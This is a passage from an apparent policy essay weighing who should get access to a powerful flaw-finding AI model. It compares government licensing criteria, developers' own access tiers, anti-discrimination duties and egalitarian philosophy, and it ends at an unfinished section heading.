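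A registered laboratory must name an official responsible for compliance, write security and safety plans, train its staff and undergo regular inspections. Each person with access must also pass a security risk assessment, in which the FBI checks criminal, immigration and other records. This approval lasts up to three years. Staff who work with the most dangerous agents face a further suitability assessment, which continues while they have access.

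Federal law lists the people who may not have access. They include people convicted of or under indictment for a crime punishable by more than a year in prison, fugitives, unlawful drug users, people dishonourably discharged from the armed forces, and foreigners who are in the country illegally. The law also excludes people whom a court has committed to a mental institution and, unless they are permanent residents, nationals of countries that the United States designates as sponsors of terrorism. These categories are crude, and some surely exclude harmless scientists, but a scientist can read them before applying.

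Officials keep some discretion. They can refuse a person whom federal agencies reasonably suspect of links to terrorism or of working for a foreign power, or refuse a registration when they judge this necessary to protect public health and safety. An applicant can appeal, but officials may consider some of the evidence without disclosing it. The rules also do not seem to set a deadline for a decision.

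| | Published standards | Reasons for refusal | Deadline | Appeal | Approval owed to the qualified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco laundries, 1885 | No | No | No | None that could succeed on the merits | No |
| Chicago park permits, 2002 | Yes | Yes | 28 days | Yes | Nearly, since only 13 grounds justify refusal |
| Select agents | Yes | From listed grounds | None fixed | Yes, partly on undisclosed evidence | Mostly, with a reserve power to refuse |
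| Mythos 5 list, June 2026 | None known | None known | None known | None known | No |

The pathogen programme shows that a government can license something very dangerous without a list of favoured names. But the programme is small. Somewhat more than 200 organisations held registrations in the early 2020s, and many more would want a good flaw-finding model.

A background check also misses dangerous people who have clean records. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist who worked with anthrax at an Army laboratory, sent the anthrax letters of 2001. It is not clear that the current screening rules, which came later, would have excluded him. Misuse is easier to detect and stop with an AI model that runs on a company's servers, because the company can log every request and cut off an account in seconds, while nobody can recall a vial that has left the laboratory.

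### The test applied to a flaw-finding model

Suppose the Commerce Department required a developer to give access to anyone who has a verified name, has the software owner's permission, can store the results securely and agrees to have their requests logged. An office would decide on each application within 28 days, and an independent panel would hear appeals.

If the security firm qualifies, officials have to approve it, even if they have never heard of it. If the hospital fails the storage condition, it learns why and can fix the problem, perhaps by letting a contractor hold the results.

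An honest hobbyist who gives a name could still fail the condition about permission, since hobbyists often look for flaws in other people's software. Many companies publish standing invitations to do this and offer rewards for the flaws people find. The hobbyist would get access if the rules count such an invitation as permission, and small drafting choices like this one would decide thousands of applications.

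A thief with a real name, a clean record and a plausible small business might also qualify. An official with a hunch about him would have to approve him anyway, unless the rules included something like the pathogen programme's clause about reasonable suspicion. Open criteria therefore remove some of the protection that a good official's instincts provide, and how much they remove depends on how good those instincts are.

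Approval would not guarantee computing time if more applicants qualified than the company providing it could serve. Officials would owe the firm only permission to use the model, which is less than the firm wants but more than it had in June 2026.

A harder problem is whether anyone could have written decent criteria in time. That June, Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, wrote in Hyperdimensional that nobody he knew in the administration had any frontier AI experience. Staff at the administration's model-testing office had reportedly been under a stop-work order for much of the crisis. Ball thought a safety standard published the day after he wrote might well be irrelevant by September.

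Ball was discussing the standards a model should meet before its release to everyone, which depend on what the newest models can do. Conditions for users should go out of date more slowly. Officials could have asked in 2016 whether an applicant had a verified identity and the owner's permission. They do need to keep revising their decisions about which models are dangerous enough to require any conditions, and how secure the storage must be.

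### Auditors and bills

Most of the proposals from 2025 and 2026 to replace case-by-case approval would regulate developers. Ball wants the government to license private auditors, as it does in accounting, to check whether the largest AI companies follow their own safety plans. He prefers private auditors because they could pay technical experts far more than agencies can, buy computing power quickly, and perhaps win the trust of foreign governments that distrust Washington.

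The government could make the auditors' certificate compulsory, or it could reward certified companies by protecting them from some lawsuits or by buying only from them. Ball expects that even a voluntary certificate would matter, because insurers and large corporate customers would avoid a company without one.

Auditing a company against its own plan will not help much if the plan is bad. Ball concedes this, but argues that the companies know more than anyone else about writing such plans, and that auditors working inside several companies would gradually learn which practices should become common standards. California, New York and Illinois already require the leading developers to publish safety plans, and he would extend that requirement nationwide. He says the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, is very close to his proposal.

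Mark and Scher examine a stricter system in which a regulator would have to approve a model before its release, as with aircraft designs, new drugs and nuclear reactors. They think Congress would have to pass a law first, because courts expect clear authorisation from Congress before an agency takes on such important questions. They also worry that normal agency procedure is too slow for AI.

| Proposal | Whom it regulates | What somebody would have to decide |
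|---|---|---|
| Licensed auditors (Ball, and the draft Great American AI Act) | Developers | Whether a company follows its safety plan |
| Approval before release (Mark and Scher) | Developers | Whether a model is safe enough to release |
| Remote Access Security Act | Foreign users, through the companies that serve them | Whether remote use needs an export licence |
| Tiered access (Toh and Jain) | Models and their users | Which conditions a user of each model must meet |

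Regulating developers could help the security firm indirectly. If audits made officials confident enough to allow a general release, no list of users would be needed. But the firm couldn't learn from an audit or a release approval what it has to do to get access while access is restricted. Of these proposals, only Toh and Jain's tiers are meant to address that, and the independent bodies they propose would still have to fill in the details. The Remote Access Security Act establishes who may decide on access but not how they should decide.

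### Criteria drafted for favoured firms

Opponents of licensing often argue that the companies it governs end up shaping it. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024) draws on its author's experience as chair of the Federal Communications Commission, which oversees more than three million licences to use the airwaves. The government had meant broadcast licences partly to promote competition, fairness and a diversity of voices. The paper says that these expectations eroded at the industry's urging and the licences came to protect the businesses that held them.

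He would prefer standards that apply to everyone. For example, the commission sets technical limits for any device that emits a radio signal, which once included a Tickle Me Elmo doll. Toymakers didn't need officials to choose them over their rivals. Open criteria are meant to achieve something close to this, so his evidence counts mainly against licences that are limited in number. As he points out, AI models are not scarce in the way airwaves are.

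*Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, an AI as Normal Technology essay written when GPT-4 was the leading model, describes lobbying for AI licences as a form of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over its own regulation. The essay objects to licences for developers, but a large company could also shape the conditions for users, for example by asking the government to require a security certificate that the company already has.

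Publication makes this harder to hide. Outsiders can read a draft condition and ask what risk it reduces, which they could not do with the framework the White House finished in August. Stan reports that the coalition that asked for the framework's release argued that secrecy entrenches the biggest laboratories and leaves everyone else uninformed.

Courts can sometimes detect a biased rule from its results. In *Yick Wo*, the U.S. Supreme Court considered how the supervisors had applied the ordinance as well as its wording, and could compare 200 refusals with about 80 laundries that continued to operate. Such proof is harder to find when the rule is new or only a dozen firms have applied. A government could make bias easier to detect by publishing how many applicants of each size it approved and refused. A determined official could still favour a friend under published criteria, but he would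 have to do it through a rule that strangers could also use.

### The cost of qualifying

A condition can be fair on paper and still keep small applicants out. Suppose secure storage, paperwork and inspections cost every applicant $60,000 a year. That comes to $10,000 per employee for the six-person firm and $1 per employee for a bank with 60,000 staff. Judge Sawyer thought San Francisco's laundry ordinance had a similar effect, tending to close the many small laundries and leave the business to large, well-funded ones.

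Some of this cost is legitimate. A stolen report on a client's software flaws does as much damage whether it is taken from a small firm or a large one, so officials should not let small firms store such reports carelessly. But the government could make compliance cheaper by approving storage services that small firms can share, charging fees based on firm size, or accepting one inspection for several purposes. A small firm could also accept a limited version of the model that examines only software its clients have registered, in return for lighter conditions.

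The Supreme Court's remark in *Bruen* about exorbitant fees suggests that making it too expensive to qualify for a right can amount to denying it. Firms have no constitutional right to a powerful AI model, but the moral argument is similar. If the state opens access to anyone who qualifies but makes qualifying so expensive that only a bank can afford it, small firms are hardly better off than if the state had limited access to a list of banks.

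### What attackers could learn

Dishonest applicants can learn from published rules what to fake. Banking has the same problem. American banks have to report cash transactions above $10,000, and because the threshold is public, people with something to hide split their money into smaller deposits. Congress kept the threshold and made splitting deposits to avoid the report a separate crime.

Officials could do the same for AI by publishing the conditions for access and making it a crime to lie about meeting them, while keeping secret the company's methods for spotting suspicious requests. A thief who knows that he needs permission from a software's owner doesn't gain much if somebody calls the owner to check, but knowing exactly how many requests trigger an investigation might help him a good deal.

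Publishing which abilities make a model dangerous enough to restrict also carries a risk. An attacker could use a threshold for hacking ability to work out which models are worth stealing, and a developer might train a model to score just below it. But attackers can often guess which models are powerful, and the government already publishes its list of dangerous pathogens. AI as Normal Technology cites decades of experience in information security to argue that dealing with risks openly works better than relying on secrecy. That experience is a clearer argument for publishing the conditions users must meet than for publishing every detail of a classified test.

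### From approval to use

Good criteria are of little use if people who meet them still can't use the model. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) looks at what happens to university researchers in ten programmes that offer them free or discounted access to AI, as the programmes stood on 19 September 2026. AI companies, public agencies and universities run such programmes, and Anthropic alone had announced 10,000 places for verified scientific groups.

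Nine of the ten programmes stated who was eligible, and she found only three hidden institutional requirements among all ten, though she had expected many. Written criteria seemed to be working at the point of admission.

The gaps concerned what happened after researchers won access. Six programmes did not say how long access would last, and seven did not report whether anyone used it. In eight or nine, depending on the coder, the public terms did not establish that a researcher who won access could use it as intended without further action by the university. This count includes unclear cases, so it does not mean that eight or nine programmes blocked anyone.

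Lavinda also followed one case closely. A researcher had won a 25-person workspace for a scientific team, but the university required a review even for free AI tools. She asked how to get approval and promised to use only public or unrestricted data. The system created a ticket, but after 18 days no one had given her a decision, asked for more documents or told her who was responsible.

The evidence is thin. AI models helped with the coding, and the two coding runs often disagreed about whether there was a clear path to use. The close study covers only one university, and Lavinda was herself the applicant. Eighteen days is not a very long wait, since Chicago gives its park officials 28. It matters more that the university had set no deadline, so she could not know whether her request was delayed or lost.

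The hospital could have the same experience. The Commerce Department might approve it within a month. Its lawyers, its insurer and the supplier of its patient-record software would then each have to agree before its one security employee could run the model, and the government's deadline would not apply to them. Lavinda proposes that programmes record how many approved people ever start using a model and how long it takes them. A government that published those figures by size of organisation could see whether the hospitals it approved were using the model or still waiting to start.

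## The case for leaving the choice to developers

If a court had ordered the Commerce Department in June 2026 to stop listing approved users of Mythos 5, the six-person security firm would still not have had the model. Anthropic would have gone back to choosing users itself, as it had in April, and no law required it to choose the firm. Barring officials from choosing users therefore doesn't make access equal, because the company that runs the servers still has to decide whom to serve.

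Leaving the choice to developers suits people who object to government selection because the state is doing it. Those who object because only some people get the model would have the same complaint against a company.

### How Anthropic chose its first partners

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven outside launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It offered up to $100 million in free use of the model and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. Open-source maintainers could apply through a separate programme, but Anthropic described no application process for anyone else.

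In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries and gave a clearer reason for its choices. It explained in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that a successful attack on any new partner's code could be catastrophic, and that for most partners it could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also got access.

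This is roughly the argument from need with a number added. The large bank might pass, and so might the company that makes the hospital's patient-record software. A single hospital could not, and neither could the security firm, however skilled its staff. Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would eventually need such tools, so it knew it was leaving out nearly everyone with a good claim.

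Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that some organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access.

### From invitations to applications

In October Anthropic moved to three tiers of access with published requirements. OpenAI started its own programme for security researchers in February, with automated identity checks, and later added tiers, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. It now calls the tiers Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Both companies also restrict their strongest biology tools. The "red teams" in the table are people who attack a system, with its owner's permission, to find its weaknesses.

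| Programme | Main use | Who may apply | Limit on users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Defense Access | Checking flaws, studying malware, responding to attacks | Organisations and individuals | None by default | Two days |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Authorised simulated attacks | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Simulated attacks on systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |
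| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Checking flaws, reviewing code, studying malware | Adults, businesses and governments | None given | None given |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Advanced security tests | Businesses | None given | None given |
| OpenAI GPT-Rosalind | Biology and drug research | Organisations | Approved staff only | None given |

The four applicants do fairly well under the rules of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. The bank can support its red team's application with evidence of the team's skill and either a security certificate or the cybersecurity section of its annual report. The security firm can apply as a small testing firm if it has been registered for a year, has two testers with recognised certificates, and can show a recent report or client reference. It then needs a second approval to work for clients, who may see only its finished reports. The hospital can seek Defense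 Access, which Anthropic recommends for most operators of critical infrastructure. The anonymous individual has to show government identification, but hobbyists who look for flaws under companies' standing invitations may apply.

This is much closer to open criteria than the government's June list was, but it still falls short of the five-part test drawn from the licensing cases. An applicant who meets the listed requirements is not guaranteed approval. One who fails may reapply after seven days, but Anthropic describes no appeal and does not promise to give reasons. Being chosen in April also still helped in October, because Anthropic moved existing Glasswing members into the highest tier, while newcomers to that tier have to show what they cannot do with the tier below.

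OpenAI gives itself more room for judgement. It considers an applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use, and the applicant's ability to "strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". That last factor is about as vague as New York's old "proper cause" rule for handgun licences. Paying for a contract doesn't guarantee access. The security firm may test a client's systems with explicit permission, but it may not use Daybreak in services for customers, and its ordinary work could reasonably fit either description. OpenAI runs a separate partner programme for products that reach customers.

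Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* explains that individuals also have to pass a government ID check and a bank-style identity check, and protect their accounts with a physical security key. OpenAI's support staff cannot override a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. The company once removed some individual users' access because of a fault in its own verification process. It apologised, but those users had to reapply for access, with no promise of regaining it.

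OpenAI first offered GPT-Rosalind, its model for biology, to qualified business customers in the United States in April, and eligible organisations elsewhere could apply from September, according to *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). During the preview, OpenAI required applicants to have legitimate research with a clear public benefit, a named person responsible for safety, and controls against misuse by insiders, according to the form in *Request access*. *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes a separate route for laboratories at American universities. University laboratories abroad seem to need a business agreement with OpenAI first. A company that chooses its own users can therefore favour its home country without an order from the US government.

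### Knowledge of the model

Lyons (2026) defends developers' judgement in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours free markets. He opposes a plan for officials to approve models before release, somewhat as they approve drugs. He argues that compliance costs would burden new companies more than Anthropic or OpenAI, and he doubts that officials could certify a model as safe when its own developers cannot predict or eliminate its errors.

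Lyons praises Project Glasswing as a better approach. Anthropic found the danger in its own tests and acted without a government mandate. He thinks companies know their models best and have reputations and sales to protect. When they make mistakes, lawsuits can make them pay for the damage, and industry standards can develop from the results.

The argument that developers know more is strongest when the decision is about the model. Anthropic's staff probably knew better than anyone in Washington what Mythos could do. But choosing users also requires knowledge of the applicants, and an intelligence agency is more likely than a developer to know that a respectable-looking software company works for a foreign government. The developer has a different advantage after granting access, because it can see how people use the model.

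Lyons's doubts about certification also apply to developers. If they cannot predict how their models will fail, they may misjudge who can safely use them. Lawsuits would be a weak remedy after an attack on a hospital, because the victims might never learn which model the intruder had used. Even if they did, a court could award damages only after the harm was done.

Companies also gain commercially from choosing who gets access. Axios points out that selective access lets Anthropic and OpenAI limit dangerous hacking tools to defenders while still making money from the tools, at a time when both companies were considering going public. The wish for revenue could lead a company to admit honest small customers whom a cautious official would ignore, but it could also lead the company to admit a large customer with poor security.

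### Competition between sellers

If Anthropic wrongly refuses the security firm, the firm can apply to OpenAI the same day, but a government that makes the same mistake can forbid both companies to serve the firm. When several sellers can each say yes, one person's bad judgement is less likely to shut out a good applicant.

Having several developers also makes a good refusal less effective, because a thief whom Anthropic turns away can try OpenAI, and he needs to fool only one of them. If several companies have equally capable models, the public's protection depends largely on the least careful of them. Anthropic estimated in June that many other developers would have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards against misuse.

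Until those models arrive, there may be only one seller of the best tool. *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026), a paper for Vanderbilt University's policy programme, describes the risk of a "serial monopoly", in which companies take turns holding a temporary lead. The security firm then depends on whichever company is ahead, at the time when being left out does it the most harm.

### A refusal without force

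An AI company that turns a firm away doesn't threaten it with prison, and the firm may still buy another model, download an open one or try to build its own. If a government refuses the firm access, it can punish anyone who serves the firm anyway.

Hayek argued in *The Constitution of Liberty* that a famous painter who will paint your portrait only for a very high fee doesn't coerce you, because you can live without the portrait. But the owner of the only spring in an oasis can coerce people who have settled nearby, because they need the water. A private refusal can therefore amount to coercion if the thing refused is essential and nobody else can supply it.

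For most businesses, Mythos is more like the portrait, because they would like it but can work without it, and rivals will soon sell something similar. For a hospital facing intruders who already have an equally good model, it is more like the spring. Pettit would be less forgiving of Anthropic in either case, since a customer who depends on its goodwill has reason to flatter it even when it behaves well.

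### Public danger and private judgement

Owners may usually choose their customers, but a company that gives a hacking tool to the wrong person endangers people who never dealt with it. A quarry owner creates a similar risk when he uses explosives near other people's houses, and he has no right to decide alone how close he may do so. The people a hacking tool endangers can vote against a government that misjudges the risk, but they have no vote at a company such as Anthropic.

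An article in Just Security about Mythos and European AI law says that Anthropic's choices appear reasonable but that the next company's might not be. It argues that democracies should not depend on corporate leaders' moral restraint when power grids, hospitals and elections are at stake. The political magazine Persuasion also objected that Anthropic had decided on its own terms what the world needed to know and who should help.

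Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepts part of this argument. Looking back on 2023 and 2024, he wrote that laws drafted before the dangers were clear might have created pointless duties and missed the main risks, so Anthropic asked for transparency first. But he now wants the government to "have the power to block or deter deployment" of models it considers too risky, according to The New Republic.

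Officials could decide whether a company may offer a dangerous model at all, and leave the company to choose its customers. Officials would then judge the danger to the public without being able to favour particular customers. This division may be hard to maintain, though, because a model might be safe with 50 careful users and dangerous with 50,000 strangers, so officials judging the danger would want to know who the users were.

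### The complaint that large companies came first

In *Anthropic Warned Big Companies About Mythos*, Scorah and Petras (2026) complained that Anthropic had turned to the world's most powerful companies and included no civil society group, labour union or AI accountability organisation. They praised the decision to warn others and acknowledged the argument that a cybersecurity problem requires a cybersecurity response.

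That argument is a good reason to give maintainers of widely used software the model before unions get it, but a much weaker reason to exclude unions and watchdogs from deciding how access should work, since that decision affects people who will never run the model. Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually take over such work.

Big companies were not the only ones to benefit. The Linux Foundation was a launch partner, and Anthropic later offered another $35 million in credits to groups that help open-source maintainers, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. A more serious worry is conflict of interest. Ramzanali and Rajan note that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia have invested billions in Anthropic, and all four were among the eleven launch partners. Any sensible list of companies whose software the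 world relies on would probably include them. But outsiders cannot easily check whether the investments influenced the choice, and a government official who gave early access to companies he had financial ties to would have to justify it.

### When a company's refusal is really the government's

The argument for developer choice also assumes that developers choose freely. In two cases, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against officials accused of getting private businesses to do what the officials could not lawfully do themselves.

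*Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963) concerned a Rhode Island commission that sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people. The commission could not ban books, but it reminded distributors that it could recommend prosecutions. It also gave its lists to the police, who usually sent an officer to ask what a distributor had done about them. One wholesaler stopped supplying the listed books. The state argued that the commission had only given advice, but the Court looked at the notices' practical effect and held that the scheme was unconstitutional censorship.

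In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association alleged that a New York insurance regulator had told Lloyd's, the London insurance market, that she would go easy on unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court held unanimously that this conduct, if it occurred, violated the First Amendment. Officials may criticise a group and try to persuade others to avoid it, but they may not coerce a private business into punishing the group's speech. Signs of coercion include the official's power over the business, the tone of the message, any mention of bad consequences, and whether the business took the message as a threat.

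The government's June request that OpenAI limit GPT-5.6 looks close to coercion by these signs, because it came soon after the export order against Anthropic. The April objection to Anthropic's expansion is harder to classify, because the public knows little about what officials told the company.

In both cases, officials put pressure on one party and another party sued. Publishers sued over notices to distributors, and the NRA sued over threats to insurers. The security firm would be in a similar position if officials pressed Anthropic to refuse it. Its legal claim would be weaker, because both decisions protect speech and it is unclear whether access to a model counts as speech. But the cases still suggest a useful moral test, which is whether the company could have said no to the officials without fearing punishment.

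Some cooperation passes that test. Anthropic reviews every application for its highest tier with the US government. If an official warns that an applicant is a front for a foreign spy service, Anthropic gains information and can still decide for itself. If the official instead hints that the government may issue another export order, the decision is no longer really Anthropic's. A refused applicant cannot tell whether the government informed Anthropic or pressured it unless someone records and discloses the government's role.

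### A duty to treat customers alike

Someone who wants equal access could instead propose restricting the companies' freedom to choose their customers. Hayek thought that when a monopolist might gain coercive power, the best remedy was probably to make it treat all its customers alike. Ramzanali and Rajan point out that English courts have imposed a similar duty on innkeepers since at least the fourteenth century. American law has applied versions of it to railways and telephone companies, and Ramzanali and Rajan want to extend it to companies that sell access to AI models.

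Their main example is Windsurf, a company whose software helps people write code using models from several developers. In May 2025 newspapers reported that OpenAI would buy it. Less than a month later, Anthropic gave Windsurf less than a week's notice that it would lose direct access to some Claude models. Anthropic's chief scientist explained that it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI. Anthropic also had its own competing coding product. The sale to OpenAI never went through, but some frustrated customers had already left Windsurf.

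The draft law in their paper would ban "unjust or unreasonable discrimination" among "similarly situated" customers in prices, access, speed and the versions of a model they can use. A company could not give its own investors, or businesses it has a stake in, first access to scarce computing power. It would also have to publish its policies on refusing service.

Ramzanali and Rajan published the proposal in January 2026, before Mythos, and were mainly concerned with commercial favouritism. The proposal could still allow exclusions for safety. A thief and a bank are not similarly situated customers for a tool that finds ways into computers, and refusing someone who can't keep the results secure is not unreasonable. The paper also calls for exceptions for unlawful activity and security risks, and would let companies offer different tiers of service if the differences are reasonable.

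The draft's wording on security should be fixed. Under one clause, nothing in the law requires a company to "protect against malicious, deceptive, fraudulent, or illegal activity". Read literally, this excuses companies from protecting anyone. The clause was presumably meant to let a company refuse service in order to protect people, and a court might read it that way, but a law about dangerous models shouldn't rely on that.

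A corrected version would have changed Project Glasswing considerably. Anthropic could have kept out everyone who failed a security test, but it would have had trouble admitting JPMorganChase while refusing an equally important and secure bank. If it lacked the computing power for both, it would have needed a neutral way to divide what it had, such as a queue or smaller allowances. The security firm could have demanded the same treatment as other qualified testing firms, but not the same access as the bank if the bank's greater importance was a reasonable ground for priority. In practice, companies would write the conditions for access and courts would check them, which would give users something like published criteria.

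Courts could make companies too willing to give people access. An honest applicant whom a company refuses can sue it, but strangers who might be harmed if it accepts the wrong person usually don't know about the decision beforehand. A legislature could reduce this risk by protecting any refusal that follows a published safety condition, as long as the company also applies the condition to its own investors and partners.

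The draft would also let a company refuse anyone on a federal list of "national security, intelligence, or law enforcement risks". It sets no standards for such a list and gives the people on it no appeal. An official who wanted to deny the security firm access could add it to the list, and a developer that wanted to stay on good terms with the government could then lawfully refuse it. So a duty of equal treatment that binds only companies would leave officials with much of the power to choose who gets access.

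## Whether it can be better that nobody has access than that some do

A company or government that has to treat all applicants alike can comply by refusing every one of them. Suppose a model is too dangerous to release to the public, but the hospital could now use it safely to find flaws in its patient-record software, because it has hired a contractor that can keep the results secure. A government that follows the all-or-nothing principle still refuses the hospital, because it cannot give everyone access. The hospital loses a chance to protect its patients, and the security firm gains nothing from the refusal because it would not have had the model anyway.

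The philosopher Richard Arneson (2014) describes the hospital's complaint in general terms. It seems unfair not to improve someone's situation when doing so would make nobody worse off, and the fact that it would increase inequality doesn't answer the complaint. But Arneson admits that this complaint assumes equality has no value in itself, so it can't be used to prove that equality has none.

### The levelling-down objection

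Levelling down means making people equal by taking from those who have more while giving nothing to those who have less. Derek Parfit's lecture *Equality or Priority?* (published 1995) uses it to object to the belief that inequality is bad in itself. Anyone who holds this belief must accept that the end of an inequality is good in at least one respect, however it comes about. That would include a disaster that destroyed richer people's extra wealth and helped nobody, or someone blinding all sighted people without restoring anybody's sight. Many people find it absurd to call either event good in any respect.

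Parfit contrasts this with a case where taking from some people helps others. Suppose all children were born as twins, one sighted and one blind, and surgeons could move one eye from the sighted twin to the blind one. Parfit was inclined to think a policy of doing this would be justified. If a developer is short of computing power, moving some of the bank's share to the hospital resembles the transplant. Refusing the model to both resembles the blinding. But withholding software is much milder than maiming people, and some of the blinding example's force surely comes from the violence.

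Larry Temkin argues in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection* that a world where everyone is blind is better in one respect than a world where only some people are, because it is less unfair. Parfit's opponents find this conclusion absurd. Temkin doesn't think such a world is better overall, and he would not blind anyone. Equality is one value among several, and he points out that pursuing justice, freedom or total happiness alone would also have terrible results.

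Temkin thinks the objection is persuasive because of an assumption he calls the Slogan, that one situation cannot be worse than another if it is worse for nobody. He tests it by imagining that wicked people begin to fare much better than they deserve, while good people fare as well as before. Nobody is worse off, but the change still seems bad in one way, because it is unjust. If an outcome can be bad without being bad for anyone, the same might be true of unfairness.

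Parfit (2012) later argued that we should reject a moral theory that gives implausible reasons, even if its final judgements are acceptable. He was answering people who defend equality on the grounds that their overall verdicts are sensible.

Even if Temkin's reply succeeds, it offers little support for the all-or-nothing principle. It gives the state a reason to regret that only the hospital has the model, but the state would have to weigh that reason against the patients' safety. The principle forbids giving the model to the hospital alone, whatever the benefit. That would be justified only if equality outweighed everything the hospital could gain, which Temkin never claims.

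Parfit also thought that people who value both equality and total benefit have no principled way to weigh one against the other. He compares a society where everyone is at 150 with one where half are at 199 and half at 200. Most such people would prefer the second, because everyone gains a lot and the inequality is tiny. But they would prefer everyone at 150 to a society with half at 101 and half at 200, which has a slightly higher total. In cases between these two, they can only say that one choice seems right.

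### Duties about how a state acts

A defender of the all-or-nothing principle can avoid the objection by treating the principle as a claim about how states should act rather than about which outcomes are good. Parfit calls people who think this way deontic egalitarians. They think it can be unjust to treat people unequally, but they don't think inequality is bad in itself, so they don't have to welcome a disaster that leaves everyone equally poor.

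One idea Parfit mentions, that fairness may require everyone to get a good if some people do, comes close to the all-or-nothing principle. John Broome's theory of fairness has a similar implication. *Treating Broome Fairly* quotes him as saying that if all the candidates for a good get the same amount, "fairness has been perfectly achieved", even if they get none. But Broome is talking only about fairness. A state may also have good reasons to meet people's claims, which it fails to do if it refuses everyone.

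Other deontic egalitarians treat equal shares as the default. When officials hand out public goods unequally, people may reasonably suspect favouritism, so officials need a moral reason for any difference. This view is easier to defend, but it allows officials to give access to some applicants and not others. The risk that an applicant will misuse the model, or let an intruder steal its password, is a moral reason to treat that applicant differently.

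It also seems to apply only to what the state itself distributes. Parfit imagines people who are about to share out some resources equally when a gust of wind blows the resources into unequal shares. If they wanted equal shares only to avoid favouritism, they have no reason to collect everything and start again, because favouritism didn't cause the inequality. A developer, unlike the wind, can show favouritism, but that isn't favouritism by the government.

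### Equal standing

In *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999), Elizabeth Anderson argues that egalitarians have worried too much about whether people have equal amounts of things. Movements for equality have mostly fought against hierarchies in which some people dominate, exploit or exclude others. She wants citizens to be able to deal with one another as equals, which requires them to justify their actions to each other by principles they all can accept.

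Citizens need equal amounts of only some things, such as votes, to have equal standing. For most goods, they need enough to take part in society as equals. Every citizen should be able to read, for example, but nobody becomes a second-class citizen by being unable to interpret obscure literary theory.

On this view, the hospital's use of a flaw-finding model doesn't make anyone its inferior, and a ban would not improve anyone's standing. The security firm's position depends on how much its trade comes to rely on such models. Having a better-equipped competitor is not oppression, but Anderson thinks people need effective access to the means of production to take part in the economy as equals. If clients stopped hiring firms that lacked a frontier model, small firms denied access could be forced out of the trade, and her argument would support their claim to access.

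Anderson also says that nobody should have to grovel to claim their share of goods. This objection may apply to organisations that spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access, and to a company hoping that an official will add it to an unexplained list. Publishing the conditions for access and the reasons for refusal would address the objection without taking the model from the hospital.

### Two firms and a laboratory

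Refusing the hospital helped nobody, but one person's advantage can make another person worse off. In a lawsuit, for example, your chances of winning fall if your opponent hires a better lawyer, even if yours stays the same.

Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift call such things positional goods, which they define as goods whose absolute value to their owners depends on the owners' place in the distribution (quoted in Tyssedal, *What is a positional good?*, 2025). Their examples include education, legal representation and political influence. They argue that if someone has more of a positional good than you, taking some of theirs away makes yours worth more. *More on Positional Goods* (2004), Brighouse's summary of their paper, adds that levelling down in this way may also be justified because it makes a competition fairer.

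Two cases with invented payoffs show the difference. In the first, two equally good security firms compete for clients. In the second, a medical laboratory uses a model to study a disease, and a bystander has no use for the model. Higher numbers mean a party is better off.

| | Nobody has the tool | Only the first party has it | Both have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favoured firm and its rival | 50 and 50 | 85 and 25 | 60 and 60 |
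| Laboratory and bystander | 50 and 50 | 80 and 50 | Not applicable |

Taking the tool from the laboratory lowers the laboratory from 80 to 50 and leaves the bystander at 50, which is levelling down in Parfit's sense. Taking it from the favoured firm lowers that firm from 85 to 50 but raises its rival from 25 to 50. The rival has reason to prefer a ban to being the only firm without the tool, because its clients have gone to the favoured firm.

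You don't have to value equality for its own sake to care about the rival. Some people think benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off, and others think what matters is whether everyone has enough. Cass (2023) describes the argument that both groups have reason to limit inequality in positional goods, because the inequality itself makes some people worse off.

If both firms can use the tool safely, though, sharing it is better for both than a ban, because each gets 60 instead of 50. A purely positional tool would leave them at 50 each when both had it, but this one also helps them do better work. *Priority and Position*, a critique by Christopher Freiman, quotes Brighouse and Swift as saying that "we cannot rely on growth" to help people who have less of a positional good. That may be true of the part of a tool's value that comes from beating a rival, but not of the extra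 10 that each firm gains here.

Even if only one firm can safely have the tool, the state might do better than a ban. The favoured firm gains 35 from having the tool alone, and its rival loses 25. If the state charged the favoured firm 25 for early access and gave the money to the rival, the favoured firm would end up with 60, more than under a ban, and the rival with 50, the same as under a ban. But officials would have to work out how much business the rival had lost, and firms would have good reason to exaggerate.

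A simpler remedy is to limit what the favoured firm may do with the tool. The firm could use it to check its own software, or software that everyone depends on, but not to sell inspections that its rival cannot match. OpenAI's rule against using Daybreak in services for customers could have a similar effect, whatever its purpose.

#### When both firms would prefer a ban

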